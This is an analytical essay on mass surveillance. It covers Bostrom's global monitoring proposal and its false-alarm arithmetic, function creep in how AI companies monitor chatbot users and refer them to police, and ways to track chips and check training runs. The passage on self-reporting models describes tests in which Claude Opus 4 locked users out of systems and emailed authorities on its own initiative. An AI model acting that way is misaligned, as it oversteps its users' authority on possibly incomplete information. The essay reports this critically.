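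Bostrom says that if the cost fell to around US$140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For 2019, this is true only if GDP is measured at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. Monitoring the roughly 7.7 billion people alive that year would have cost about $1.08 trillion. That was about 0.8 per cent of world GDP at purchasing power parity (roughly $135 trillion), but about 1.2 per cent at market exchange rates (a little under $90 trillion). Purchasing power parity suits the wages of local monitoring staff better than it suits cameras and chips, which cost much the same everywhere.

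At $140 per person, monitoring 8.2 billion people would cost $1.15 trillion a year. World GDP at market rates has since grown to about $115 trillion, so this is still about 1 per cent. But in a country that produces $700 per person a year, $140 is a fifth of the economy, and Bostrom's argument requires every country to take part. He claims only that the system would probably save money at this price by reducing ordinary crime, not that it would cost this much.

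Bostrom notes that he says "almost nothing" in the paper about the potential downsides of surveillance and global governance because people already know them well, and he tells readers not to infer that the objections are weak. He later describes some of them in a paragraph, including that despots could become safe from rebellion and that people could grow guarded and conventional. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the downsides.

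### How many alarms would be real

A system like this has to find very few dangerous people among a great many harmless ones. Suppose that one in a million of the world's 8.2 billion people is dangerous, or 8,200 people in total, and that the system detects 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. These rates are invented, and generous for software that has to infer a person's intentions from video.

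The system would correctly flag about 8,100 dangerous people and wrongly flag about 8.2 million harmless ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be real. In general, if p is the share of people who are dangerous, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

share of alarms that are real = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

For half of the alarms to be real, f(1 − p) must equal dp. Since p is tiny, f must be roughly dp, or about 0.0001 per cent, which is a thousandth of the rate in the example.

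| False-alarm rate | People wrongly flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 8.2 million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01 per cent | 820,000 | about 1 in 100 |
| 0.0001 per cent | 8,200 | about half |

Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If officers arrested everyone flagged by a system with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, they would arrest a thousand innocent people for every real plotter, ten times as many.

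In his vignette, an officer first looks at the feed and may just ask the wearer what is going on. If this second check also caught 99 per cent of dangerous people and wrongly passed on 0.1 per cent of harmless ones, about 8,000 dangerous people and 8,200 harmless ones would remain under suspicion, so about half of the suspects would be dangerous. This holds only if the two checks make independent mistakes, and an officer who watches the same video of a chemistry teacher mixing powders may make the same mistake as the software.

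The example also does not specify the period that the 0.1 per cent rate covers. Officers around the world would have about 22,000 false alarms to check each day if the rate is yearly, which is feasible, but 8.2 million a day if it is daily.

Missed attackers are a more serious problem for Bostrom's purpose. With 99 per cent detection, the first check misses 82 dangerous people, and adding the second raises that to about 163. The system would still prevent most of the destruction if each of them could destroy a city, but it would fail if any one of them could release a disease that kills billions. To miss fewer than one person on average, it would have to detect more than 99.98 per cent of dangerous people. Making the system more sensitive would usually cause more false alarms, so the worst technologies would require the most intrusion.

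### What Richards's principles rule out

Better software could reduce mistakes, but some objections would apply even to a system that made none. In *The Dangers of Surveillance* (2013), the American law professor Neil Richards argues that watching people gives the watcher power over them. The watcher can blackmail them, steer their behaviour, or sort them into groups and treat each differently. Even an honest official who comes across an unrelated offence can choose whether to prosecute.

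His main example is the FBI's surveillance of Martin Luther King. Looking for private information that would discredit King, the bureau tapped his home telephone from October 1963 until the middle of 1965 and admitted hiding microphones in his hotel and motel rooms on 16 occasions. This power can also outlast the government that created it. Most former communist states in Eastern Europe restricted access to secret police files, mainly to prevent blackmail of political candidates, but the files were still used in political struggles.

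Richards proposes four principles for surveillance law:

- The law must deal with government and corporate surveillance together, because data passes between them.
- No domestic surveillance programme may exist in secret.
- Total surveillance is illegitimate, even with authorisation.
- Courts should recognise surveillance as a harm, so that people can challenge it.

The High-tech Panopticon could satisfy the second principle, since everyone would notice the device around their neck. Richards requires the state only to disclose that the programme exists and what it can do, not to tell individual suspects that it is watching them. The Panopticon plainly violates the third principle. Richards's model is American wiretapping law, which requires police to give a judge their reasons before they listen and to show that listening is necessary. They must also limit how long they listen and avoid collecting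 irrelevant conversations. Bostrom's system would instead record everyone first and look for grounds for suspicion afterwards.

*Addressing the Harm of Total Surveillance*, a reply to Richards's article, gives a reason to object to the system even if it is left on standby. It finds his focus on protecting people's reading and thinking too narrow, and recommends limiting the potential of technologies to carry out broad and indiscriminate surveillance. A system on standby already has that potential, although leaving it on standby might seem to answer Richards because nobody would be watching yet.

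Richards wrote about threats on the scale of ordinary terrorism. Bostrom points out that even the attacks of September 2001 were very small by the standards of his paper. Total surveillance is easier to rule out when the alternative is an occasional bombing than when it is the loss of several cities a year. Richards says that surveillance can be necessary, but he doesn't discuss a weapon that anyone could make at home. His principles are therefore a strong case against building the Panopticon today, but a less certain guide to what a country should do if such a weapon appeared.

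### The risk of permanent tyranny

A government that could stop anyone from preparing an attack could also stop anyone from organising against it. Bostrom acknowledges this danger, and his emphasis on worldwide coverage makes it more serious. He writes that if one attacker could cause a pandemic that killed billions, a state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would be a "delinquent member of the international community". Effective global governance would force it to comply. But if a world authority became tyrannical, no other country could intervene or take in exiles. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, Bostrom says, it "could be game over for political progress".

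Bostrom's definition of devastation makes this trade harder to justify. Humanity could recover from the death of 15 per cent of its people but not, by definition, from a permanent tyranny. Someone who gives great weight to the long-term future therefore has a particular reason to hesitate before reducing the risk of devastation by increasing the risk of tyranny. That reason is weaker if the invention could kill everyone, so the case for the Panopticon depends heavily on which kind of black ball one expects.

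Ćirković adds that tyranny might create more of the people the system is meant to stop. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is poor evidence of how often this happens. If Bostrom's reasoning about orders of magnitude is right, doubling the apocalyptic residual would raise the risk only slightly, about as much as halving it would lower it, so oppression would have to enlarge the group many times over before this effect mattered much.

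Cremer and Kemp (2024), who study existential risk themselves, make the broadest criticism. In *Democratising Risk*, they argue that the field should consider "response risk", the danger that a measure against catastrophe does more harm than good. Governments often use a threat to justify emergency powers and then keep them, which Cremer and Kemp call the "Stomp Reflex". The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and its provisions broadly underpin the country's present surveillance network. Fear of nuclear war left the president with sole power to order a nuclear attack. Governments could use a threat of extinction to justify almost any measure.

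Cremer and Kemp also doubt that the surveillance would work. They say there is little to no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States, and that the organisations most likely to create dangerous technologies, such as military industries and large technology firms, are often the ones that run the surveillance. The second point is stronger for AI, because a system that watches citizens would not reveal what a government was training in its own data centre. The first is weaker because it concerns existing programmes, which mostly collect communications, whereas the proposed system would put a camera on every person.

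They propose stopping dangerous technologies instead. They cite the 1976 treaty against hostile weather modification, which seems to have curtailed further research after the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War. The treaty was a success, but it is a modest precedent because few people could have changed the weather in secret at home.

### The replies

Bostrom's defenders can say that Cremer and Kemp misdescribe him when they call the Panopticon his "preferred solution". The proposal is conditional, because only a general defence against every possible Type-1 technology would require surveillance on this scale. He advises anyone trying to protect civilisation to start with partial measures. But Cremer and Kemp are right that readers can easily miss the condition. Bostrom's paper mentions "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" in an opening box of policy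 implications but discusses the downsides much later, and an official looking for a justification might read only the box.

The partial measures might be enough. Bostrom suggests background checks in some biology laboratories, better tracking of dangerous equipment, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that customers don't need their own machines. If only a million people had access to a dangerous technique, the rates in the earlier example would give, on average, one dangerous person and about 1,000 false alarms. The ratio would be as bad as before, but investigators could examine 1,000 cases carefully, and everyone else could go unwatched. Targeted screening fails if the technique becomes so easy that anyone can use it, and Bostrom warns that its protection might be temporary. For the dangers people can identify now, targeted screening is much better than the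 Panopticon.

Another reply is to accept more monitoring but make it less intrusive. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who helped Bostrom with the manuscript, argues that software might check for one danger without exposing everything else, much as a sniffer dog can find explosives in one suitcase without anyone opening the others. Bostrom hopes to achieve something similar through structured transparency, in which an overseer learns only the answer to an agreed question and several independent parties must consent before the system operates. This would answer many of Richards's worries about blackmail, but somebody would still decide what the system looked for, and a tyrant could have it search for political leaflets instead of explosives.

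Bostrom also argues that a surveillance system built carefully in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny, because no one would need to build one hastily after an attack. This is possible, but the history that Cremer and Kemp describe suggests that governments tend to add powers in a crisis regardless of the powers they already have.

### Where the disagreement lies

Much of the dispute over universal surveillance is about facts, some of which are hard to obtain. Researchers can test how accurately software recognises preparations for an attack and whether DNA suppliers can screen orders well enough. Historians can compare how often governments give up emergency powers. Nobody can yet say whether a technology that would destroy civilisation by default (Bostrom's "black ball") is possible, or what share of people would use one.

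Other questions are about values, and better data wouldn't settle them. One is how many innocent people the police may stop to catch one attacker. Another is whether constant monitoring wrongs people even if nobody ever misuses the recordings. Richards holds that surveillance must be accountable to a self-governing public, so even a flawless system would be illegitimate if the public couldn't control it. People may also disagree about whether a small chance of permanent tyranny is worse than a larger chance of losing a billion lives.

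Cremer and Kemp also disagree with Bostrom about who should decide. They want ordinary citizens to deliberate on which risks to take and to approve measures against catastrophe before governments adopt them. Bostrom writes that, considering his hypothesis alone, it would in theory be enough if one dominant superpower could impose a solution on everyone else in a sufficiently dire emergency.

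## Function creep in the monitoring of AI users

AI companies already run a modest version of the monitoring that Bostrom imagined. Software scans chatbot conversations for signs of danger, employees review what it flags, and the company reports some users to the police. Few people object to catching someone who wants help with a nerve agent, but surveillance scholars worry about what else a company or government will use the system for once it is in place.

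### What Koops means by creep

Hundreds of publications a year complain of function creep, but the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops found none that analysed the idea when he wrote *The concept of function creep* (2021). He defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the "proper activity" of a system that processes data.

A system's proper activity is what people accept as its purpose. *Function creep*, a teaching page on digital ethics, gives the example of a hammer, whose function is to hit nails even though it could also crush a skull. A change is transformative if the system starts doing a different kind of thing. If a car park's cameras read twice as many number plates, they are doing more of the same, but if the operator starts passing the plates to immigration officers, the cameras have a new function. The change is imperceptible if people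 don't recognise it as a change of kind when it happens, perhaps because each step was small. That makes it contestable, because people who might reasonably have objected never had the chance.

Innovation can change a system as much as function creep does. The difference, according to Koops, is that in function creep nobody has properly acknowledged that the change is transformative and needs discussion. A company that plainly announces a new use and defends it is innovating, though the new use may be a bad one. People who call a change function creep are demanding a debate that should already have happened, but the term doesn't establish whether the change is justified.

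Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, objects that this way of talking treats creep as an exception. Developers build such software to be repurposed, so a system that controls staff access to a site can easily become an attendance register and then a check on who is wearing a mask. Wisman (2013), in *Purpose and Function Creep by Design*, had already asked whether EU policy on internet-connected devices amounted to planned creep. Kornweitz adds that people can fear a new use before it exists. When the UN's World Food Programme announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data analytics and defence firm, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would think they were supplying data to US agencies. The programme said Palantir had no access to the personal data.

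Kornweitz's point applies strongly to language models, because a model that can check a conversation for signs of a bomb plot can also check it for signs of tax evasion if its instructions are changed. But if all repurposing counts as function creep, the term no longer distinguishes the changes that need justification. Koops's narrower definition is more useful for judging a particular case.

### The usual steps

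Function creep tends to follow a pattern:

1. An institution builds a system for a grave and narrow purpose that few people would oppose.
2. The system creates a lasting asset, such as an archive or a piece of detection software.
3. Somebody asks to use the asset for another purpose, which costs little because it already exists.
4. The institution changes the rules, often where few people will notice.
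5. People get used to the new use, and the next request starts from there.

Eurodac, the EU's database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, followed most of these steps. A regulation of December 2000 created it to help governments work out which country was responsible for an asylum claim, and it began running in January 2003. It kept the fingerprints of applicants aged 14 or over for up to ten years. A 2013 regulation allowed police, from July 2015, to search the database when investigating terrorism or other serious crimes. A 2024 regulation lowered the minimum age to six and added facial images.

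The European Parliament voted on these changes, and the EU's data protection supervisor publicly objected to police access. Because the changes were made openly, Eurodac is a doubtful case of creep under Koops's definition. But the openness was little help to someone who had given fingerprints in 2010 to claim asylum and whose record the police could search five years later.

Function creep can also happen without an archive. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos being uploaded to its cloud storage with a list of digital fingerprints of known child abuse images. This is called client-side scanning because the check runs on the user's device. Its supporters saw it as a way to protect privacy, since little or no information would leave the phone unless the software found a match.

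Fourteen security specialists, including Schneier, disagreed. Their paper, *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2021), argues that such scanning creates serious risks for everyone while giving the police doubtful help, and that it can fail, be evaded and be abused. The list creates the danger of function creep because the software on the phone works the same way whatever the list contains. Whoever controls the list could add a protest poster without redesigning anything. Apple promised to refuse government requests for such additions, and it abandoned the plan in December 2022.

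Apple never switched the system on, so nobody can say whether its list would have grown, but the technique had already spread. Technology companies first used lists of digital fingerprints to detect child abuse images, and in December 2016 four large platforms announced a shared list for terrorist propaganda. They did so openly and many people would approve, so this too is evidence more of expansion than of creep.

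### How companies monitor conversations

A chatbot company can usually scan conversations without putting a scanner on anyone's phone, because they reach its own servers in readable form. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company monitors ChatGPT. It uses classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and tools that recognise known files to look for signs of harm in what users write and how they behave. Trained staff read the flagged conversations in context, including patterns in the user's earlier behaviour. They may dismiss the case, pass it on for a deeper investigation or ban the user, who can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

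OpenAI's rules forbid weapons development, terrorism and the destruction of computer systems, as well as threats and harassment, so the company uses one process for both catastrophic misuse and ordinary crime. Anthropic has run classifiers aimed specifically at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons since it released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A classifier can block a dangerous answer without anyone learning who asked for it. It becomes a surveillance tool when the company stores the result and links it to an account.

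OpenAI's April statement gives no retention period for flagged chats. Anthropic's privacy terms in 2025 allowed it to keep flagged conversations for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven, whereas it normally erased a chat within 30 days of a user deleting it. Longer retention helps investigators see patterns that develop slowly, but it also creates an archive of the conversations most likely to embarrass or incriminate users, including those whom the software flagged by mistake.

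Identity checks make this archive more revealing. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued identity document before they could use some of its most advanced models through its API. The check was meant to prevent misuse, and it does make it harder for a banned customer to return, but it also means that a flagged request may be linked to a verified name.

Once a company has stored user data, other people soon ask to use it. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have erased, including chats that users had deleted, because the *New York Times* and other publishers wanted evidence for their copyright suits. OpenAI had to keep saving new chats until late September. Governments also request data. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 75 requests for the content of accounts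 in the second half of 2025, and the company disclosed data in response to 62 of them. In the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, requests for content rose to 146, and requests for other account data rose from 224 to 620. Part of the increase may reflect a growing number of users, and police requests backed by legal process are an ordinary part of criminal justice. But these figures show that the archive is useful to people who had no part in the decision to create it.

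### Police referrals and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI described its police referrals in *Helping people when they need it most*, a long post about mental health from August 2025. The company said it might tell the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It said it would not refer cases of self-harm, because ChatGPT conversations were so private. The Futurism journalist Noor Al-Sibai called this a quiet announcement, buried in the middle of the post, and reported that people were incensed.

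OpenAI had been applying a threshold for referring users to the police since at least June 2025, when its software flagged an account for possible violence. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm critical of the company, recounts that about a dozen employees reviewed the account. Some wanted to contact the Canadian police, but their leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the user instead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that, according to the police, the same person killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026.

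On 26 February OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's minister for AI that in June 2025 the company had not seen "credible and imminent planning". She said it had since loosened its criteria, so that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and that it would have referred the account under the new rules. She also disclosed that the killer had used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the killer's name became public. She promised a direct line to the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

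The dispute continued after the letter. In September the government of British Columbia sued OpenAI in California, asserting that "one telephone call" to the RCMP, Canada's federal police force, "could have prevented the tragedy", as Owen reported in *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026). Separately, the province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the shooting, and the company asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

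By then referrals had become routine. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, describes a post of 30 October in which OpenAI disclosed the number of referrals it made from July to September. The company gave no breakdown by country or type of threat, no number of arrests and no figure for any earlier quarter. OpenAI volunteered information to the authorities more often in those three months than governments had asked for the content of accounts in the previous six months.

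OpenAI extended the system again in the same post. ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the accounts of people who have several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). Users OpenAI believes are under 18 will get less practical information about weapons, even if they show no sign of violent intent. The company estimates age with software and has not committed to publishing how often its estimates are wrong.

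Anthropic has also reported users to the police. Wilkins reported in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (2026) that a Florida woman faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counted two voluntary referrals within six weeks and found no published threshold for either. One concerned a user in San Francisco who had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) found at least nine police reports that year over threats to Anthropic's staff and offices. Five involved threats in conversations with Claude, and the company handed over identifying information even when its security staff doubted that a threat was credible. Any employer may report a threat to its staff, but few can also read the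 private conversations of the person they are reporting.

### Models that report users themselves

In all these cases a person decided to call the police. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the company's tests of the model, reported that the model sometimes acted on its own initiative. When testers gave it access to tools such as email, placed it in scenarios where its users were doing something seriously wrong, and instructed it to act boldly, it often locked the users out of systems or wrote to journalists and the authorities. In one test it emailed American regulators about a company falsifying drug trial results.

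An office assistant had learned through training to inform on people, which nobody had intended, and Anthropic discovered this by testing it. This is closer to the imperceptible change Koops describes than most corporate decisions are, although he was writing about systems whose uses people change. The behaviour also bypassed every safeguard in the companies' written policies, including human review and the threshold for referral.

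One defence of the behaviour starts from Hartzog and Silbey's worry that automation removes people who might refuse an order. An assistant that never reported a fraud would make that loss worse. But an employee who suspects fraud can ask colleagues, check the files and be held responsible for a false accusation. A model may see only the documents that someone chose to show it, and copies of the same model in thousands of offices could make the same mistake. Anthropic warned in its system card that the behaviour could misfire when the model had incomplete or misleading information. The tests were artificial, and a model in an ordinary chat window cannot email anyone, but the risk grows as companies give AI agents access to their accounts and let them work for hours unattended.

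### Telling creep from a justified extension

A system that does more than it did a year ago may simply have improved. Several kinds of evidence would point to creep instead:

- the company started a new use before it told anyone;
- it lowered its threshold without new evidence of danger;
- a growing share of cases concerned matters less grave than the ones that justified the system;
- it never withdrew a use that turned out to work badly.

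Two facts about OpenAI's record fit Koops's definition of function creep fairly well. The company was already judging users against a threshold for police referral when it described the practice in August 2025, in a place where few readers would look. It also began revising its criteria several months before O'Leary's letter explained the revision. What happened after the shooting fits the definition less well, because elected ministers publicly demanded more referrals and the company responded in public. People therefore noticed the new threshold, whether or not they agreed with it.

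The gravity of the cases is harder to judge, because OpenAI publishes no breakdown. Its October post linked to two examples, one involving a Brazilian farmer accused of planning to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers, and the other involving cyberstalking in Florida. Cyberstalking is a serious crime, but much less grave than a mass shooting or an attack with a biological weapon. Two examples chosen by the company can't show a trend. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic has moved its threshold, because the company hasn't published one.

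Critics often predict that monitoring for weapons will end in monitoring for dissent. This is a slippery-slope argument. Many people dismiss such arguments as fallacies, but *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, a law review article, treats them more charitably, as chains of decisions in which accepting one justification makes people more likely to accept the next. The final outcome need not be highly likely, but the argument must explain why each step makes the next more likely.

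Suppose four more decisions lie between classifiers for weapons and the monitoring of dissent. With invented numbers, let each have a 70 per cent chance if a company already has an archive of flagged chats and a 30 per cent chance if it doesn't. The risk that the archive adds is:

P(dissent monitoring | archive) − P(dissent monitoring | no archive) = 0.7⁴ − 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.24 − 0.01 = 0.23

That is a large increase, even though the outcome remains unlikely. If the archive made no difference to any of the four decisions, the two terms would be equal and the argument would fail, however bad the outcome. A critic therefore has to show how the archive would change at least one of those decisions.

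Technology alone is a poor explanation for function creep. Bøge and Lauritsen, in *Reassembling surveillance creep*, note that scholars and the public often write as if surveillance spread by a logic of its own, although Lyon and others have warned against this. They contrast this view with work that looks for causes in what people do, such as finding creative new uses for a system. The title of Naarttijärvi's *Function Creep, Altered Affordances, and Safeguard Rollbacks* names three ways a surveillance system can change. A government can find a new purpose for it, it can become capable of more while its purpose stays the same, or someone can remove a protection. OpenAI's loosened criteria are closest to the third, while its software's growing ability to spot patterns across several conversations is an example of the second.

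Liability is the best-supported explanation for function creep in this case. Before the shooting, OpenAI had a reason not to report users, because it worried that an unannounced police visit could distress a young person. Afterwards, a provincial government sued the company for not calling the police. A user reported by mistake may never learn why the police came, and has less money for lawyers than a government does. So the company can expect to pay more for missing an attacker than for making a needless report, and it will tend to report more people. This explains an expansion from reporting imminent attacks to reporting vaguer threats, but not to reporting political opinions, which would probably require pressure from a government.

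### What monitoring may have prevented

The argument for monitoring rests partly on a case in which OpenAI did not call the police. Its software flagged a future killer eight months in advance, and some of its staff wanted to act. British Columbia's claim about a single phone call remains unproven, because the police would have needed grounds to act and a good idea of what to do. But a call would have given them a chance, and banning the account achieved very little because the killer had another one.

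OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. The Brazilian case gives this some support, since the referral may have saved a child's life. The company passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's justice ministry, and police arrested the farmer. He spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the farmer may have been jailed on an incomplete record of the conversation.

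The evidence is stronger for crimes that leave victims or files behind. A known abuse image is much easier to identify than an intention, and OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, from November 2026, announces a new detection tool and support for police investigators. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes fraudsters who used ChatGPT to write more convincing messages to their victims. Monitoring also interfered with surveillance of citizens when it exposed ChatGPT users who were working on a protest-finding tool for China.

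None of these cases involves a weapon of mass destruction, although such weapons are the gravest reason for reading people's conversations. The classifiers may deter or block the few people who try, or few people may try. Companies may also keep the most serious cases secret. There isn't enough public evidence to tell which explanation is right, so the best-documented benefits of monitoring come from cases of ordinary crime. False alarms will probably outnumber real ones, as they would in Bostrom's system, so the benefits depend on what happens after a conversation is flagged.

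### Remedies

Purpose limitation is the oldest legal answer to function creep. The GDPR requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process them in ways incompatible with those purposes. Kornweitz points out that it is often unclear which purposes are incompatible, and that police and intelligence agencies can override the rule in the name of national security. The rule also offers less protection when the stated purpose is broad. "Safety" would cover almost anything a company might want to do with a conversation, whereas "detecting requests for help in making biological weapons" would rule out using the resulting flags to investigate harassment or in hiring, unless the company publicly adopted another purpose.

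The legal scholars Stefano Fantin and Plixavra Vogiatzoglou propose building the rule into police software. The software would pause when a use seemed incompatible and wait for a person to approve it. Kornweitz objects that a pause can hurt people, such as someone waiting for official documents. That objection has less force for chatbots, because most users lose nothing if a company pauses before using old safety flags for a new purpose. A pause could do harm when an attack is imminent, but a company could write an exception for that in advance.

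Deletion dates are harder to get around, because nobody can repurpose a record that no longer exists. But deletion can also remove information that the police later need. OpenAI gave the police information about the Tumbler Ridge account eight months after banning it, which it could not have done if it had erased everything after 90 days. A sensible rule might delete dismissed flags within weeks and keep confirmed threats for longer, so that people whom the software flagged by mistake don't stay in the archive for years. The New York order shows that a court can suspend even a firm deletion date. Deletion also leaves the classifier in place, available for a new list of targets. To limit that kind of creep, companies would have to publish what their classifiers look for and announce any addition before it takes effect.

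Separate custody means no single team holds both the conversation and the user's identity. A reviewer would read a flagged chat without a name, and someone else would release the name only if the case met the threshold for referral. This protects users from a curious employee, and it might have made Anthropic's security staff explain why they needed the identity of someone whose threat they doubted. It protects users less from the company, since both teams answer to the same executives, or from a government that can order both teams to hand over what they hold. An outside custodian would be safer if someone could hold it accountable.

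Fresh authorisation requires a new decision, with published reasons, for each new use. This remedy comes closest to Koops's diagnosis because it forces someone to acknowledge that a change is transformative. Koops thinks people need to understand the concern behind the label "function creep" before they can respond to it, and he recommends regular assessments in which those responsible for a system explain why a change fits its purpose. OpenAI has promised a public report on its safeguards every six months, starting in early 2027, but has left itself free to choose which figures to include. A report published after a change, without referral numbers by category, would do little to help people contest the change.

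Authorisation can't prevent expansion that most legislators want, as Eurodac shows. But it can put an end date on each permission, so that a company or government has to come back with evidence that the new use worked. For police referrals, that evidence would include how many people the police visited, how many they found to be dangerous, and how many had only written something alarming to a chatbot.

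## Checking chips and models without exposing people's data

To enforce a limit on dangerous AI, a regulator has to find out what companies are using large computers to build. Reading chatbot conversations doesn't reveal this, though it may catch a user who wants help with a weapon. Inspecting the computers is hard because, as Shavit (2023) explains in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a developer can use the same chips to train a beneficial model or a criminal one, and the two jobs differ at most in their code and data. An inspector who read all the code and data would learn which kind of model was being trained, but would also see customers' files, trade secrets and the model's weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model.

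Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, use the term "bundling problem" for cases where proving one fact reveals others. A driver's licence proves that a customer is old enough to drink, but it also shows the barman her name and address. Appointing a trusted inspector creates another problem, because the inspector then knows more than anyone else and somebody has to watch them.

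### What an overseer might watch

Researchers have proposed tracking where chips are, how large training runs are, who rents computing power and what AI agents do. Each item on this list provides more useful information than the one before it, but also exposes more about people.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, addresses chip location. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 there in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner interviewed one of three CSET researchers who had compared ways of locating exported chips. The three judged that only physical inspection and timing a signal, known as a ping, were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

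A ping works because no signal travels faster than light. If a trusted server sends a message to a chip and the reply arrives after a time t, the chip's distance d from the server must satisfy:

d ≤ c × t / 2

Here c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply proves little, since a busy network also causes delays. The chip has to sign its reply with a secret key, or a smuggler could leave a decoy in Singapore to answer for it. Reuters quotes Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, as saying that such tracking would give a general, country-level location. That is enough to suggest smuggling, and the timing reveals nothing about the chip's work.

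The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. They also say that pings have serious limitations. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which the chip designer Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him they could track chips, though never in writing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia has also announced a tool that lets customers monitor their own chips across data centres, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

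In November 2026 legislators were considering adding the bill to the annual defence act, whose final text was due in December. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and a choice of several methods, including "periodic" audits. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that a smuggler who knows when the auditors are coming can move the chips back in time. This is a good objection, and random visits would answer it.

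Even a perfect location check doesn't show who is using a chip. A chip in Singapore could be serving a US company's local customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China, as Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore treats checking who acquires or accesses computing power as a separate task. Fist, Lennart Heim and colleagues had proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud companies, which rent out computing power, should keep records on their largest customers and help regulators enforce the rules. A cloud company already knows who pays and roughly how much computing they use. But some of the largest cloud companies also develop AI, so requiring them to ask customers more questions could reveal their competitors' plans to them.

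AI agents are the hardest of these to monitor without also monitoring people. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposed giving agents identifiers, monitoring them in real time and logging what they do. With identifiers, Hugging Face could have learned whose agents were attacking it in July 2026, provided the agents hadn't removed them. Logs are more informative, but the log of an agent that books someone's medical appointments and answers her email also records her private life. Chan and colleagues recognised the danger to privacy and offered more and less intrusive versions of each measure.

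### Five parts of a controlled flow

Bostrom hoped to make his surveillance system less intrusive through structured transparency, which lets an overseer learn only the answer to an agreed question. Trask, Ben Garfinkel and colleagues divide structured transparency into five parts and illustrate them with the example of a letter. The last column of the table below applies the same parts to a check on a training run.

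| Part | What it guarantees | In a letter | In a check on a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Those who handle the information can't read it | The envelope | The test uses the company's records without showing them to the inspector |
| Output privacy | The recipient can't work back from the answer to the private facts | The writer leaves sensitive details out | "Under the limit" doesn't reveal the data or the weights |
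| Input verification | The information comes from the right source | The signature | The records come from the company's real chips |
| Output verification | Nobody has interfered with the processing | The wax seal | The computer ran the agreed test and reported the true result |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the agreed use alone | A safe that only the recipient can open | Company and regulator must both approve a new question |

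Privacy and verification normally conflict. A tax auditor checks a total by looking at the payments behind it, so a more thorough audit exposes more of them. Trask and colleagues argue that cryptography can weaken this conflict, because a computer can test private records and prove that it ran the test correctly.

### Proving that a training run stayed under a limit

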